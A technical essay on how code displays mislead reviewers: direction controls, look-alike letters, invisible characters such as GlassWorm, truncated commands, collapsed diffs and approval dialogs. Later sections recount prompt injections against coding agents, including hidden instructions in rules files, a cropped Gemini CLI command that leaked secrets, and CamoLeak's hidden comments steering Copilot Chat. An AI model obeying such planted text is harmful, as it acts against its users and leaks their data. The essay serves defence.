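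GitHub adds a banner to any file that contains direction control characters. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) says that people can ignore the banner if the characters are intentional and well formed, and otherwise recommends an editor that shows them. The site also displays the code points itself. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) extended the warning to hidden Unicode text in general, because such text can cause code to be misread, "especially by AI". The banner doesn't block anything, so legitimate Hebrew text can pass, but the reviewer has to work out whether the controls are harmless.

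The display can also reorder a deceptive line when a compiler warning quotes it. An early version of GCC's warning was hard to understand for this reason when a Red Hat developer tried it on the Trojan Source programs. GCC now prints every character outside basic English text as a code point in these warnings, so the line appears in its stored order. This works well for finding an attack, but it also turns a Hebrew comment into a row of numbers.

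The Unicode Consortium recommends that editors show the invisible control characters while preserving their effect on the text. Its example is an Arabic string that says YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If an editor shows the controls as symbols but doesn't apply them, the string appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. A compiler warning should show the stored order, but someone editing an Arabic sentence needs to see it as its readers will.

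### Why a ban is not enough

Early in 2022, the Consortium assembled specialists in text, programming languages and developer tools to work on the problem. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) describes the result, Unicode Technical Standard #55, which also contains the earlier example of the missing safety check. The standard advises against banning direction controls, and two of its examples show why.

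In one example, a line of Rust appears to shift a number right by eight bits, which divides it by 256. The file contains a left shift, which multiplies by 256, so 1,024 becomes 262,144 instead of 4. Invisible right-to-left marks surround the `<<` operator. Each mark counts as a right-to-left letter, so the display treats the operator as right-to-left text and mirrors it to show `>>`. The mark is not one of the nine controls listed in Rust's 2021 advisory. It also has no matching closing character, so a rule against unclosed controls does not apply to it.

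A longer list would catch that line, but not the second example, a loop in the language Ada. On the screen, the loop appears to run from alef, the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, to tav, the last. The file stores tav before alef, and Ada treats a range from a later letter to an earlier one as empty, so the loop never runs. The line contains only Hebrew letters and ordinary code, with no invisible characters, so like the subtraction described earlier, it would get past any ban that did not cover Hebrew itself.

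People who write right-to-left languages run into the same problem even when no one intends to deceive. In another of the standard's examples, a programmer translates an error message and a variable name into Hebrew. The display then splits the message in two and shows the values after it in the wrong order. A direction control in the right place can correct a line like this, if the programming language accepts one there. Banning direction controls would therefore leave the people who most often need them with a misleading display.

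### Ordering code by its structure

The standard mainly recommends that editors and review sites order code according to its grammar. The software first divides each line into the units whose order matters to the programming language, which the standard calls atoms. A variable's name is one atom, an operator is another, and the text of a comment is separate from the symbols that begin and end it. The software then lays out the atoms in one direction, normally left to right, and applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each atom.

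In the subtraction, the Hebrew name still reads from right to left, but it now stays in front of the minus sign and the 100. The marks around the shift operator can no longer reverse it, because they belong to a different atom. A control in a comment cannot move the symbol that ends the comment. This makes the display accurate without changing the file or deciding which characters look suspicious.

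Software can't display every character from left to right in stored order, because that would make Hebrew and Arabic illegible or misleading. The standard gives an example of an Arabic string that would look like a badly drawn "welcome" under such a rule, although the program would print "forbidden father".

Microsoft's Visual Studio orders code by atoms, as VS Code has done since version 1.66, except that both always lay out comments from left to right. This method only works if the editor can recognise the syntax of the language it displays, and the text inside an atom can still be misleading. For example, a Hebrew comment in Java may contain `/*`, which begins a comment but appears reversed and looks like `*/`, which ends one. The standard recommends a warning for this case, and colours or type styles that show how far the comment extends.

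### Converting files so that they display correctly elsewhere

Code also appears in places that display it without parsing it, such as e-mails, compiler messages and diffs in a terminal, where many coding agents show their work. For these, the standard specifies how to convert the file itself. A tool removes directional marks from the gaps between atoms and inserts left-to-right marks where a right-to-left atom could disturb what follows. In comments, it adds an isolate where the text may start from the right, and closes any control that would otherwise affect the code after the comment.

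The converted program does what it did before, and converting it again changes nothing. The conversion removes the misleading marks around the shift operator, so every screen shows a left shift. It also adds a mark after the Hebrew name in the subtraction, which keeps the number on the correct side. If the tool can't correct a line, for example because a string leaves a control open, it reports an error. A project can require the conversion for every contribution so that reviewers see the right order even on a site that doesn't support atoms.

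The conversion works only in languages that allow directional marks between atoms, as Ada and Rust do. It does not handle web pages or strings that contain code, and strings with unpaired brackets can still display incorrectly. It also conflicts with Rust's default checks, which since 2021 have denied the isolate that the tool adds to Hebrew comments. A Rust project with such comments has to switch off the check or give up that part of the conversion.

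## Look-alike letters and characters that do not show

An editor that orders code by its structure puts every character in the right place, but a reader can still mistake one character for another. Many Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters look the same in most fonts, and some characters are invisible.

### A loop that clears only the diagonal

The Unicode Consortium's standard for source code illustrates the problem with a short C function that appears to set every number in a matrix, or table of numbers, to zero. An outer loop goes through the rows with a counter named i. An inner loop goes through the columns with a counter that also looks like i, and writes a zero at position i of the current row.

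The inner loop's counter is a Cyrillic letter (U+0456) that looks identical to the Latin i (U+0069) in most fonts. The compiler therefore creates two variables. The inner loop counts with the Cyrillic one, but the line that writes the zero uses the Latin one, which changes only when the outer loop reaches the next row. In a matrix with three rows and three columns, the function clears the first number of the first row three times, then does the same to the second number of the second row and the third number of the third row. The other six numbers keep their old values.

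Someone who retyped the function from the screen would use the Latin letter throughout, and the copy would clear the whole matrix. This is a display mismatch by the copying test described earlier, even though the file contains no control characters and the letters appear in the order they are stored.

The same thing happens by accident. In another of the standard's examples, a Russian programmer wants to name part of a program "HTTP" plus the Russian word for "response", Ответ. The programmer starts typing the Russian word with the keyboard still set to Latin letters, notices, deletes the letters that look wrong and switches layout. The Latin O stays because it looks right. When the programmer later types the name correctly, with a Cyrillic O, the compiler reports an error, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it".

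### Two functions that appear to share a name

Boucher and Anderson tested look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, in the same twelve languages as their direction controls. They wrote two functions that both appeared to be named sayHello, one with a Latin H and the other with the Cyrillic letter that has the same shape. The deception worked in every language except assembly and Solidity. They describe how an attacker could use it to replace a function that scrambles passwords for storage. The false version would send the original password to an outsider, then return the correct result.

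The C and C++ compilers gcc and g++ rejected the test programs as containing stray characters. This was more a limitation than a defence, because the researchers used version 7, and GCC did not accept letters like these typed directly into names until version 10. Rust's compiler produced the program but gave a purpose-built warning that the name used "mixed script confusables", with a suggestion to check it. Boucher and Anderson praise the warning as well designed and as a sign that at least one compiler team had taken the problem seriously.

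Code viewers were worse at revealing look-alike letters than at revealing direction controls. IntelliJ and Notepad++ had shown the controls, but they drew the Cyrillic letter like any other, as did GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The letter looked unusual only in Eclipse and vim on Windows, which failed to draw it properly.

MITRE gave the problem its own CVE number, CVE-2021-42694. Boucher and Anderson think it probably belongs under CWE-1007, the software-weakness catalogue's entry for displays that do not let users tell homoglyphs apart. Under that entry, the display is the thing to fix. The Unicode Consortium argues that a better display cannot solve the problem directly, because the two look-alike names may be far apart in a file or in different files. A Cyrillic name becomes suspicious when the same program has a Latin name that looks like it, so a tool has to compare names.

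### Comparing names by their skeletons

Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard #39, set out the usual method of comparison. Software converts each name to a "skeleton", in which characters that look alike become the same character. Two different names are confusable if their skeletons match. For names written from left to right, the conversion has four steps:

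1. Separate accented letters into a plain letter and an accent, as with the Ü described earlier.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, the character that a published table uses to represent that shape.
4. Separate accents again, in case the third step introduced any.

If a name contains Hebrew or Arabic letters, the software first puts the characters in the order in which the screen shows them.

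One of the standard's examples is the English word "scope" and a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks the same. Neither has accents or invisible characters, so only the third step matters:

| Shape on screen | Latin name | Cyrillic name | Prototype of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | U+0073 | U+0455 | s |
| c | U+0063 | U+0441 | c |
| o | U+006F | U+043E | o |
| p | U+0070 | U+0440 | p |
| e | U+0065 | U+0435 | e |

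The names differ in all five code points, but both have the skeleton "scope", so the software flags them. It would flag the two counters in the matrix function for the same reason. The table also covers resemblances within one alphabet. The prototype of a capital I is a small l, so the false PayPal address of July 2000 has the same skeleton as the real one. Two names of different lengths can also match, because a prototype can be longer than the original character, as when œ becomes o followed by e.

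A skeleton is only for comparison. It may mix several alphabets and can change with a new version of Unicode, so software should not show it to users or replace the original name with it.

The table maps 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's personal blog post *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, but it does not include every resemblance. In *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, the same blogger compared character shapes by computer and found pairs from different scripts that the standards omit. Many involve the Arabic letter alef, which is a vertical stroke when it stands alone and so resembles strokes in Thai, Korean and Chinese. The blogger cautions that alef often changes shape inside a word, which makes many of these pairs less dangerous in practice. Davis and Suignard acknowledge that the table also misses two spellings of the Tamil word *shri*,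 which look identical on some common platforms even though the letters that differ are normally easy to distinguish. This resemblance appears only when several letters combine, whereas the table compares single characters with other characters or sequences.

The method also flags some names that readers can tell apart. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the table treats A and C as alike, even if they don't look alike. It also equates the Turkish dotless ı with the ordinary i, because the two look the same with an accent added. Davis and Suignard accept these false matches because a more precise measure of similarity would need far more computation and better data.

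A tool's designer must also choose which names it compares. The simplest tools compare names within one file. Rust's compiler compares all the names in a package, which catches a look-alike defined in one file and used in another. A compiler could instead compare only names that are available at the same point in the program, including those from outside libraries. This method would avoid warnings about unrelated variables, but it is the hardest to build. The Unicode Consortium wants names compared in the editor or, at the latest, during compilation. A check that ran only after a successful build would never explain the Russian programmer's error, because that code does not compile.

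### Checking a single name for mixed alphabets

When software has only one name to examine, it can check whether all the letters could belong to the same writing system, or script. Davis and Suignard list the scripts in which each character occurs and look for one that all the characters share. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. "Circle" passes if all its letters are Latin. If two of them are Cyrillic, the characters have no script in common, and the name counts as mixed.

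Checking for names that mix alphabets catches "paypal" with a Cyrillic a, even if the real name appears nowhere nearby. It misses the PayPal address with the capital I and "Circle" with the digit 1 in place of the l, because all the letters in both are Latin. It also misses the Cyrillic version of "scope", which uses only one alphabet, and the counter in the matrix function, because a one-letter name cannot mix alphabets.

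The check also raises false alarms in multilingual code. A Russian web server may well have a name that joins "HTTP" to the Russian word for "request". The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends dividing names at capital letters and underscores, as readers do, and checking each part separately. Here one part is Latin and the other Cyrillic, so neither raises a warning. But in the name with the accidental Latin O, the second part starts with a Latin letter and continues in Cyrillic. The software flags it because it looks like an ordinary Russian word but isn't one. A part that visibly mixes scripts, such as Latin and Hindi letters, can pass because nobody would mistake it for a single alphabet.

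The consortium advises against simply highlighting every letter that resembles an English one. In a Russian or Greek project, this would mark so many harmless letters that developers would turn the highlighting off, even though they are the most likely to type a letter with the wrong keyboard layout. Flagging every name that has a possible look-alike would also mark too many harmless names. Even "circle" has a Cyrillic look-alike, so Davis and Suignard suggest considering the context. In an address that ends in .com, for example, the Cyrillic version deserves a warning and the Latin word does not.

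### Characters that draw nothing

Unicode's invisible characters also have ordinary uses. Zero-width characters take up no space but can affect the letters around them. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, and Davis and Suignard give an example in which adding one changes the word for "names" into "a letter". A zero-width joiner makes letters connect, and the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs one for the first syllable to look right. A zero-width space marks where a line may break, which is useful in languages such as Thai that do not put spaces between words.

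Variation selectors specify which form of the character before them the font should display. One slants the equals sign inside a mathematical symbol, and another makes a heart appear as a coloured emoji instead of a plain black one. Tag characters were originally meant to record the language of a text. Unicode has abandoned that use, but the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales still use them to identify the country.

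Since Unicode 15, the security rules for names have excluded joiners by default. Software that supports Persian or Sinhala names can allow them where they normally change a word's appearance. This rule works less well for Tamil, where most of the sequences it permits look the same with or without the joiner. Skeletons have the opposite problem, because the second step removes invisible characters and so gives the two Persian words the same skeleton even though they look different.

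Boucher and Anderson tried to create a second function whose name differed from the first only by an invisible character. Nearly all the compilers and interpreters they tested reported an error. Apple's C compiler gave only a warning, while SQL and the zsh shell accepted the name. Strings are more vulnerable because they can hold almost any character. Two strings that look the same will compare as unequal if one contains a zero-width space. After Boucher and Anderson published their work, other programmers suggested placing an invisible character between the two symbols that end a comment, so that the compiler does not recognise the ending. In a Rust example, the function on the screen appeared to print a message, but its whole body was a comment, so the program printed nothing.

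### GlassWorm

In these examples, an invisible character changes how a program treats the visible code, but attackers have also stored entire programs in invisible characters. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido first found this technique in March 2025, in malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It became widely known that October, when another company, Koi Security, gave the name GlassWorm to an attack on extensions for the VS Code editor.

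The attack began on 17 October 2025 in Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's public marketplace for such extensions. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that seven extensions with more than 10,700 downloads were affected that day. Koi Security's list later grew to 13 extensions on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's marketplace. The malware stole passwords and access keys for npm, GitHub and Git, looked for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and let the attackers route their traffic through the victims' computers.

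A reviewer who opened an affected file would have seen a blank area where the malicious program was stored. JavaScript does not run the invisible characters by itself, so the file also needed a short piece of visible code to convert them into a program and start it. On the screen, this code appeared to process an empty string. A careful reader might have asked why, but could not have read the program itself.

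Koi discovered the attack through monitoring rather than by reading the code. Its software detected abnormal behaviour in an extension named CodeJoy, and its researchers investigated.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) says that the reported total of 35,800 downloads overstates the size of the attack, because it includes downloads by bots and others that the attackers generated to make the extensions look popular. The foundation also rejects the word "worm", because the malware did not spread by itself. It says the attackers used some of the keys for releasing extensions that developers had accidentally published. The malware then stole more credentials, which could help the attackers reach more projects. The foundation cancelled the leaked keys, removed the extensions and declared the incident closed on 21 October.

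On 6 November, Koi Security (2025) found three more affected extensions on the same marketplace. It estimated about 10,000 new infections, but this figure is close to the extensions' combined 9,700 downloads, so the foundation's objection may apply to it too. Koi also gained access to the attackers' server and found a partial list of real victims, including a government body in the Middle East. By then Aikido had also found the hidden code in GitHub repositories, where the attackers used stolen credentials to add it to further projects. This confirms that each theft could lead to others, but not that the process was automatic.

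A larger wave followed in 2026. Makari reports that attackers altered GitHub repositories between 3 and 9 March, and that a search found at least 151 of them. The real number was higher, because the owners had already deleted many affected repositories. Aikido also found two npm packages and one VS Code extension from 12 March with the same hidden code. The search looked for the visible code that did the converting, which worked because the attackers had reused it.

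The surrounding changes were small corrections, documentation updates and new version numbers in each project's style, so they would not have made a reviewer suspicious. Makari suspects that the attackers used AI to write them, since producing more than 151 tailored changes by hand would not have been feasible, but also suggests that the attackers may have adapted earlier changes.

OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, connected this wave with two others that security companies reported on 13 and 14 March. One involved 72 extensions on Open VSX, and the other hundreds of Python projects whose owners had lost control of their accounts. In October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) linked GlassWorm to two more VS Code extensions with thousands of installations. The name GlassWorm now covers a series of related attacks, so these totals do not show how many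 projects contain invisible code.

### Hidden text in instruction files

Coding agents read instruction files that describe how a project's code should be written. These files are a natural place for hidden text, because agents routinely follow them and people often copy them from other projects. Hidden text here also doesn't need the visible code that exposed GlassWorm, because a language model receives the invisible characters as part of its input, and some models can interpret them without help.

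The security company Pillar Security demonstrated this in March 2025 with instruction files for two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. On the screen, the file gave ordinary advice about writing web pages. Invisible characters in the file contained a further instruction, which made the assistant add a script from an outside website to the page without mentioning it. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for reviewing what the assistant produced. A user could have found the script in the new code, but the instruction that caused it was still hidden, so the assistant could add the script again after the user deleted it.

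An attacker may not need to hide the text, because even visible instructions go unnoticed if the agent reads the file before its user does. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a Markdown file that appeared in a Downloads folder and was written to make Codex install a malicious package.

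### What GitHub and Visual Studio Code show

Since May 2025, GitHub's banner has covered hidden Unicode text in general, but it was not designed for look-alike letters. A Cyrillic i is visible, so GitHub would have no reason to show the banner for the matrix function.

VS Code also marks potential homoglyphs by default, as does GitLab. It outlines any character that has a variation selector attached, as the Unicode Consortium recommends. But VS Code marks individual letters as homoglyphs, which the consortium advises against. To limit false alarms, users can exempt the letters of languages they work in. A Russian developer who does this may lose the warning about a Cyrillic letter in an English name. A comparison of skeletons would still find that letter.

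Makari writes that the characters in the GlassWorm attacks are invisible in nearly every editor and review tool. That is hard to reconcile with these warnings, at least when someone opens an affected file on GitHub or in VS Code with the default settings. The more serious problem is that many people never open the file. Someone who installs an extension normally sees its name, description and download count, but not its code. An attacker with a developer's stolen credentials can often add code to a project without a review. GitHub had announced its wider warning ten months before the attackers altered those 151 repositories.

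A coding agent that reads a project's files directly does not receive GitHub's banner either, and its user may read only the agent's summary. To protect users in these cases, software has to check the stored characters before anyone installs or runs the code. Open VSX announced automated scanning of new extensions in October 2025. Until then, the marketplace had mainly investigated extensions after someone reported them, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*.

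## Cropped, collapsed and rendered views that leave things out

GlassWorm's characters were hard to find because they are invisible. Ordinary letters can be just as hard to find if they don't fit on the screen or if a website collapses the text they are in.

### How much of a command fits on the screen

The traditional terminal window is 80 characters wide and 24 rows high, so it holds 1,920 characters. It can show all of a command up to that length, 40% of one with 4,800 characters and 6% of one with 32,000. In an approval dialog, the question and options also take up room. If they fill six rows, 1,440 characters remain for the command, or 4.5% of the 32,000-character one. Blank spaces count towards these totals, so the visible part may contain very little to read.

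Cropping does the most harm when it is unmarked. Suppose the display shows the first 1,920 characters of a command and gives no sign that there are more. The screen would look the same if the command ended there. In the notation used earlier, b is the long command, b′ is the short one, and R(b) = R(b′). If the display adds "30,080 more characters", the two commands no longer look the same. The reader still sees only 6% of the long command, but now knows that approving it means approving something unread. Without that notice, someone who retyped the command from the screen would produce a different command without realising it.

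### A Windows field that stopped at 260 characters

A Windows shortcut is a file that opens something else, often a program, and can pass it instructions. A cautious user can first check the Target field in the shortcut's properties window, which should show the whole command. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability*, the file format allows up to about 32,000 characters, but the window displayed only the first 260 and gave no sign that it had left out the rest. Attackers filled the visible part with blanks, so the harmful part ran without appearing in the window.

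Text that a box never displays is easy to mistake for a line that is too long for the box but can be scrolled into view. In *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491*, Kolšek (2025) admits making this mistake. Kolšek, whose company sells its own patches for Windows, at first assumed that anyone could scroll to the hidden text, and so agreed with Microsoft that the problem didn't need fixing. Months later, Kolšek noticed that scrolling did not reveal it.

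Trend Micro's *ZDI-CAN-25373*, a summary of research by the security company's Peter Girnus and Aliakbar Zahravi, reports nearly 1,000 malicious shortcuts that used this trick, from campaigns going back to 2017. The company believes the true number of attempts is much higher. It found that 11 state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used the technique, though it could not attribute hundreds of the files with confidence. Attackers often hid the file type as well. Help Net Security's *APTs have been using zero-day Windows shortcut exploit* (2025) explains that Windows always hides the .lnk ending, so attackers could make a shortcut look like a PDF.

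The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records the exchange with Microsoft. The initiative, part of Trend Micro, reported the flaw on 20 September 2024. A week later, Microsoft decided it did not meet the bar for a fix, and had not changed its view by March 2025, when the researchers published their findings. Microsoft told Help Net Security that it would "consider addressing it in a future feature release". In October, the security company Arctic Wolf described new attacks of this kind on Hungarian and Belgian diplomats. Microsoft still declined to call the flaw a vulnerability, because the user has to open the file and Windows warns about shortcuts from the internet.

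The Properties window misled the people it exists for, those who check a file's details. Microsoft reasonably pointed out to SecurityWeek that people rarely do this, and that the typical victim, who double-clicks a supposed PDF, never sees the Target field. MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), contains two very different severity scores, 7.0 out of 10 from the Zero Day Initiative and 3.3 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

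Microsoft eventually corrected the window so that it shows the entire command, but did not announce the change as a security fix. According to the MITRE record, the change came with version 25H2 of Windows 11 and with the October 2025 updates for version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. Kolšek heard that Microsoft had begun in June and activated the change gradually, and found it working on one test computer in August. The text still sits in a single short line, so a user may have to copy a long command into a text editor to read it.

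Microsoft changed R, the picture, to match what runs, but Kolšek's company changed E, what runs, to match the old picture. If someone opens a shortcut from Windows Explorer, the file browser, and the command is longer than 260 characters, the company's patch runs only the first 260 and warns the user. Kolšek argues that this patch would have broken all of the roughly 1,000 known malicious shortcuts, while Microsoft's repair helps only users cautious enough to look, who would probably not have opened the file anyway.

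The patch can interfere with legitimate shortcuts. The Windows interface limits a person to 260 characters, so longer commands come from software, some of which may have a good reason to create them. Kolšek also concedes that an attacker can fit a harmful command into 260 characters.

Showing the whole field doesn't help if the field is wrong. Researcher Wietze Beukema found ways to make a Windows shortcut display one target and run another. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify*, Microsoft declined to class these as vulnerabilities too.

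### Coding agents that ran more than they showed

Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that the agent could run commands its user never saw. If a command contained a long stretch of blank space, the program could display only the part before it but run the whole command. In Tracebit's demonstration, the user asked about an unfamiliar project and saw the agent search a file. The same command also sent an outside server the user's environment variables, settings that can include passwords and access keys.

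A prompt injection in the project led the agent to propose the command, and a faulty check treated it as one that the user had already allowed. The cropped display then hid the evidence. Tracebit thought that without the blanks, a user would probably have recognised the command as malicious, though only after it had run.

Google raised the report's priority on 23 July and released a fixed version, 0.1.14, two days later. The new version displays the hidden part of the command and asks the user to approve the additional programs in it. Google said that its security model relies on sandboxing, and that anyone who works without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning. But working without one was the default, and users can't tell from a general warning about the session what a particular command will do. Tracebit also examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, which did not appear vulnerable.

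Before version 2026.5.18, the approval dialog in OpenClaw, the agent whose tool titles could disturb the terminal, could shorten a very long command. Once the person agreed, the program ran the full command. The attacker had to be a logged-in user, according to the vulnerability database maintained by NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes a fault in both the display and the binding (the link between an approval and one exact action). It classes the flaw as an authorisation error, whereas MITRE's record files the Windows case under misleading interfaces. GitLab's classification suits an approval dialog better, because a person who saw only the beginning of a command has not authorised the rest.

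### Lines that end in one program and not in another

A screen also leaves out the characters that end lines. The reader sees only the line breaks and assumes that the compiler starts a new line in the same places. The C program described at the beginning relies on the line separator (U+2028), which the editor treats as a line break but the compiler does not, so what looks like a safety check on a new line is really part of a comment.

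Text that an editor displays as part of a comment can run as code. In an Ada example from the Unicode Consortium, a comment warns that the program must not return yet because it first has to close a file. The editor shows a small symbol before the word "return" but keeps everything on one line. Ada treats the character behind that symbol as the end of the line, which also ends the comment. The text after it is a valid instruction to return, so the program returns before closing the file.

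The colours that mark comments seldom help here, because an editor applies them according to its own rules for where a line ends. It colours the C check as active code.

A language that does not accept all of Unicode's line endings can reject the ones it does not recognise, but the Unicode Consortium warns that it must reject them even inside comments. Ada 2012 accepts the full set, while Rust recognises only the line feed. Editors should display every line ending in the Unicode rules as a new line and never drop an unexpected one. An editor that knows the language can also treat a comment as continuing until the next line ending that the language accepts. It would then colour the C check as part of the comment.

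An editor can also offer to convert all line endings in a file to one kind. In the C example, this would change what the program does to match what the screen had shown. Each of these repairs requires almost no work from the reviewer, since the people who maintain languages and editors do it.

### Files that a review site folds away

Code-review websites leave text out because large diffs are slow to load and tiring to read. GitHub's *Repository limits* says that the site automatically loads 400 lines of changes for a single file and can load at most 20,000, so a reviewer of a file with 20,000 changed lines first sees 2% of them. Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs* sets lower limits for Bitbucket. Debian's *diff_limits.md*, a copy of part of GitLab's manual, gives GitLab's limits, which an administrator can change.

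| Site | Limit for one file | Limit for the whole diff | Most files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 20,000 lines or 500 KB | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | 300 |
| GitLab (default) | none listed | 50,000 lines or 200 KB | 1,000 |
| Bitbucket | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB | 8,000 changed lines | 200 |

GitHub does not show anything beyond its limits. GitLab starts collapsing files when a diff reaches a tenth of any limit (5,000 lines, in the case of the line limit), and a reviewer can expand them with a click. Once a diff exceeds a limit, GitLab labels it "Too large" and the reviewer can't expand it on the page, but can still download the changes and read them in another program.

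Sites also collapse files by type. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* explains that the site collapses several kinds of software-generated files because they rarely need review. These include lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside packages a project uses. Changing a few lines in a lock file can therefore bring a lot of new code into the project.

GitHub, like GitLab, hides generated files by default. A settings file in the project can mark more files as generated, so a contributor can propose a change to what reviewers will see later. On GitLab, the new setting takes effect only after someone merges it, so a reviewer has one chance to object. A project that relies on review should treat changes to this file as seriously as changes to the code.

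When GitLab collapses a file because of its size, it displays the message "Some changes are not shown" and a button for expanding the file. Reviewers can still miss the message. In GitLab's *Diffs are collapsed too aggressively and collapsed diffs are difficult to spot*, a user complains that the site regularly collapses ordinary handwritten code, and that collapsed files are hard to see among the colourful expanded ones. "A lot of code can hide in this tiny box!" the user writes, and suggests marking the boxes in orange or red.

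Another request, GitLab's *Collapse or hide a subset of files in Merge Requests*, asks for more collapsing, so that a reviewer can read the changes people made without scrolling through pages of generated code or closing hundreds of files by hand. The two users disagree about the remedy, but both fear that a reviewer will overlook a change that matters, either because the site has collapsed it or because it is buried among changes that nobody needs to read.

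Reviewers can also have GitLab hide changes that affect only whitespace, which is convenient when someone has tidied the layout of a whole file. In Python, though, indentation determines which instructions belong to a condition or a loop. Moving a line four spaces to the left can make it run in every case instead of only after a successful check, and a reviewer who has hidden whitespace changes may not see the change.

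### Comments and addresses that formatting hides

Programmers usually write project descriptions and explanations of their changes in Markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and emphasis. A website converts the text to HTML, the language of web pages, for display. The reader sees a link's label but not its address, as with the false links in terminals, and doesn't see HTML comments, which are notes for people who edit the source. These comments have legitimate uses, such as explaining to contributors how to fill in a template.

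A coding assistant may read source text that the rendered page does not show its user. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a test of this on GitHub. Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the company, put an instruction for GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, in a hidden comment in the description of a pull request (a proposed change). The project's owner received the usual notification, but GitHub did not display the comment anywhere. When a different user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, it read the comment and followed the instruction. In one test, it recommended a malicious package.

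Mayraz also got the assistant to leak access keys and details of unpublished vulnerabilities from private projects, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. The security company MintMCP reports that GitHub responded on 14 August 2025 by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying images, which the attack had used to carry the data out. That measure addressed the leak but did not give the person reading the pull request a way to see the comment the assistant had read.

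### What each remedy costs the reviewer

Wrapping long lines removes the need to scroll sideways, and it would have made Microsoft's repaired window much easier to use. But wrapped text takes up more height. A command of 32,000 characters fills 400 rows of 80 characters, or nearly 17 terminal windows of 24 rows each. If it contains a stretch of 1,920 blanks, the reader can scroll to an empty window and reasonably conclude that the command has ended.

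A reviewer can miss text that a long run of blanks has pushed out of view. The display can prevent this by replacing the blanks with a label giving their number, which brings the text back into view. This adds only a second or two of reading if the software leaves ordinary indentation unlabeled. Counts also help with collapsed files, and GitLab's file headers already show the number of lines added and removed. But a count doesn't show how important the hidden lines are, and three changed lines in a lock file may matter more than 3,000 in a file of test data.

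Reviewers need the source to read an HTML comment or see where a link leads. GitHub shows the source of a Markdown file through a button labelled Raw, but a reviewer has to suspect something before pressing it. Showing the source beside the formatted page avoids this problem, but each version gets only half the width of the screen, and a careful reader has to read the same text twice. For a long document, it may be better to show the formatted page with only the hidden comments and link addresses inserted. This is quicker to read, but the reviewer has to trust the software to find everything the formatting hides.

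A review tool can also block approval until it has shown everything. This adds no work for a command that fits in the window. But a diff of 20,000 lines would fill 400 screens of 50 lines each, and at ten seconds a screen the reviewer would scroll for more than an hour. The tool could record that each line had been on the screen, but not that anyone had read it. GitLab has a voluntary checkbox for marking a file as viewed, which resets if the file changes. That is probably as much as the designers of a review site can ask of reviewers for large diffs.

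Refusal is more practical for commands, because most are short. The agent's software can decline to run a command that is too long to show, much as Kolšek's patch declines to run anything after the 260th character. Declining the whole command is safer than cutting it, because the first part can do something different without the rest. The developer then has to split the command up or save it as a script and review the file, but this inconvenience only affects commands that couldn't be read in full in the dialog.

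## Approval dialogs that misstate an agent's action

An approval dialog can show every character of a short command in the right order and still mislead the reviewer. Its accuracy also depends on facts outside its text, such as which file a name refers to and whether the program waits for an answer.

### What an approval dialog consists of

An approval dialog shows an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the action's target. It often adds a description, which in many agents the model writes. It rarely shows when the person's answer takes effect. The action, target, description or timing can each be wrong even when the other three are right.

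An approval dialog can misstate an action if it is based on a command's text instead of its effect. Adversa AI's *SymJack* describes coding agents whose permission prompts had this flaw, so a copy command that looked harmless could change the agent's own settings.

A description such as "Run the test suite" may not match the command shown with it. In 2025, researchers at Checkmarx showed that attackers can falsify such descriptions, but Anthropic classed the researchers' reports as informational and Microsoft said the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*.

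Some programs act first and ask afterwards, though people assume that a program waits for their answer and then does what it showed them. In other programs, an attacker may be able to swap the action after the person has approved it, which Weng lists among the ways existing approvals fail.

An approval dialog can show the wrong target because the operating system has to look up which file a name refers to. GhostApproval, a series of flaws that the security company Wiz published in July 2026, depended on this.

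### How one file name can lead to another file

A path is a file's address. For example, `/home/ana/shop/settings.json` is the path of a settings file in the `shop` project, inside Ana's personal folder. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens that other file or folder instead, and the program reads or changes its contents.

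Links have many ordinary uses, such as sharing settings between projects. Ana, for example, can make `settings.json` in each of her projects a link to `/home/ana/team/settings.json`. If an agent working on her shop project then asks to edit `settings.json`, the edit appears to affect only the shop, but it changes the settings of every linked project.

The canonical path is a file's full address after the system has followed every link, including links in place of folders, and removed shorthand such as `..`, which means the folder above. In this example, it is `/home/ana/team/settings.json`. Comparing this path with the shop's folder shows that the file is outside the project, whereas comparing the path as first written would wrongly place it inside.

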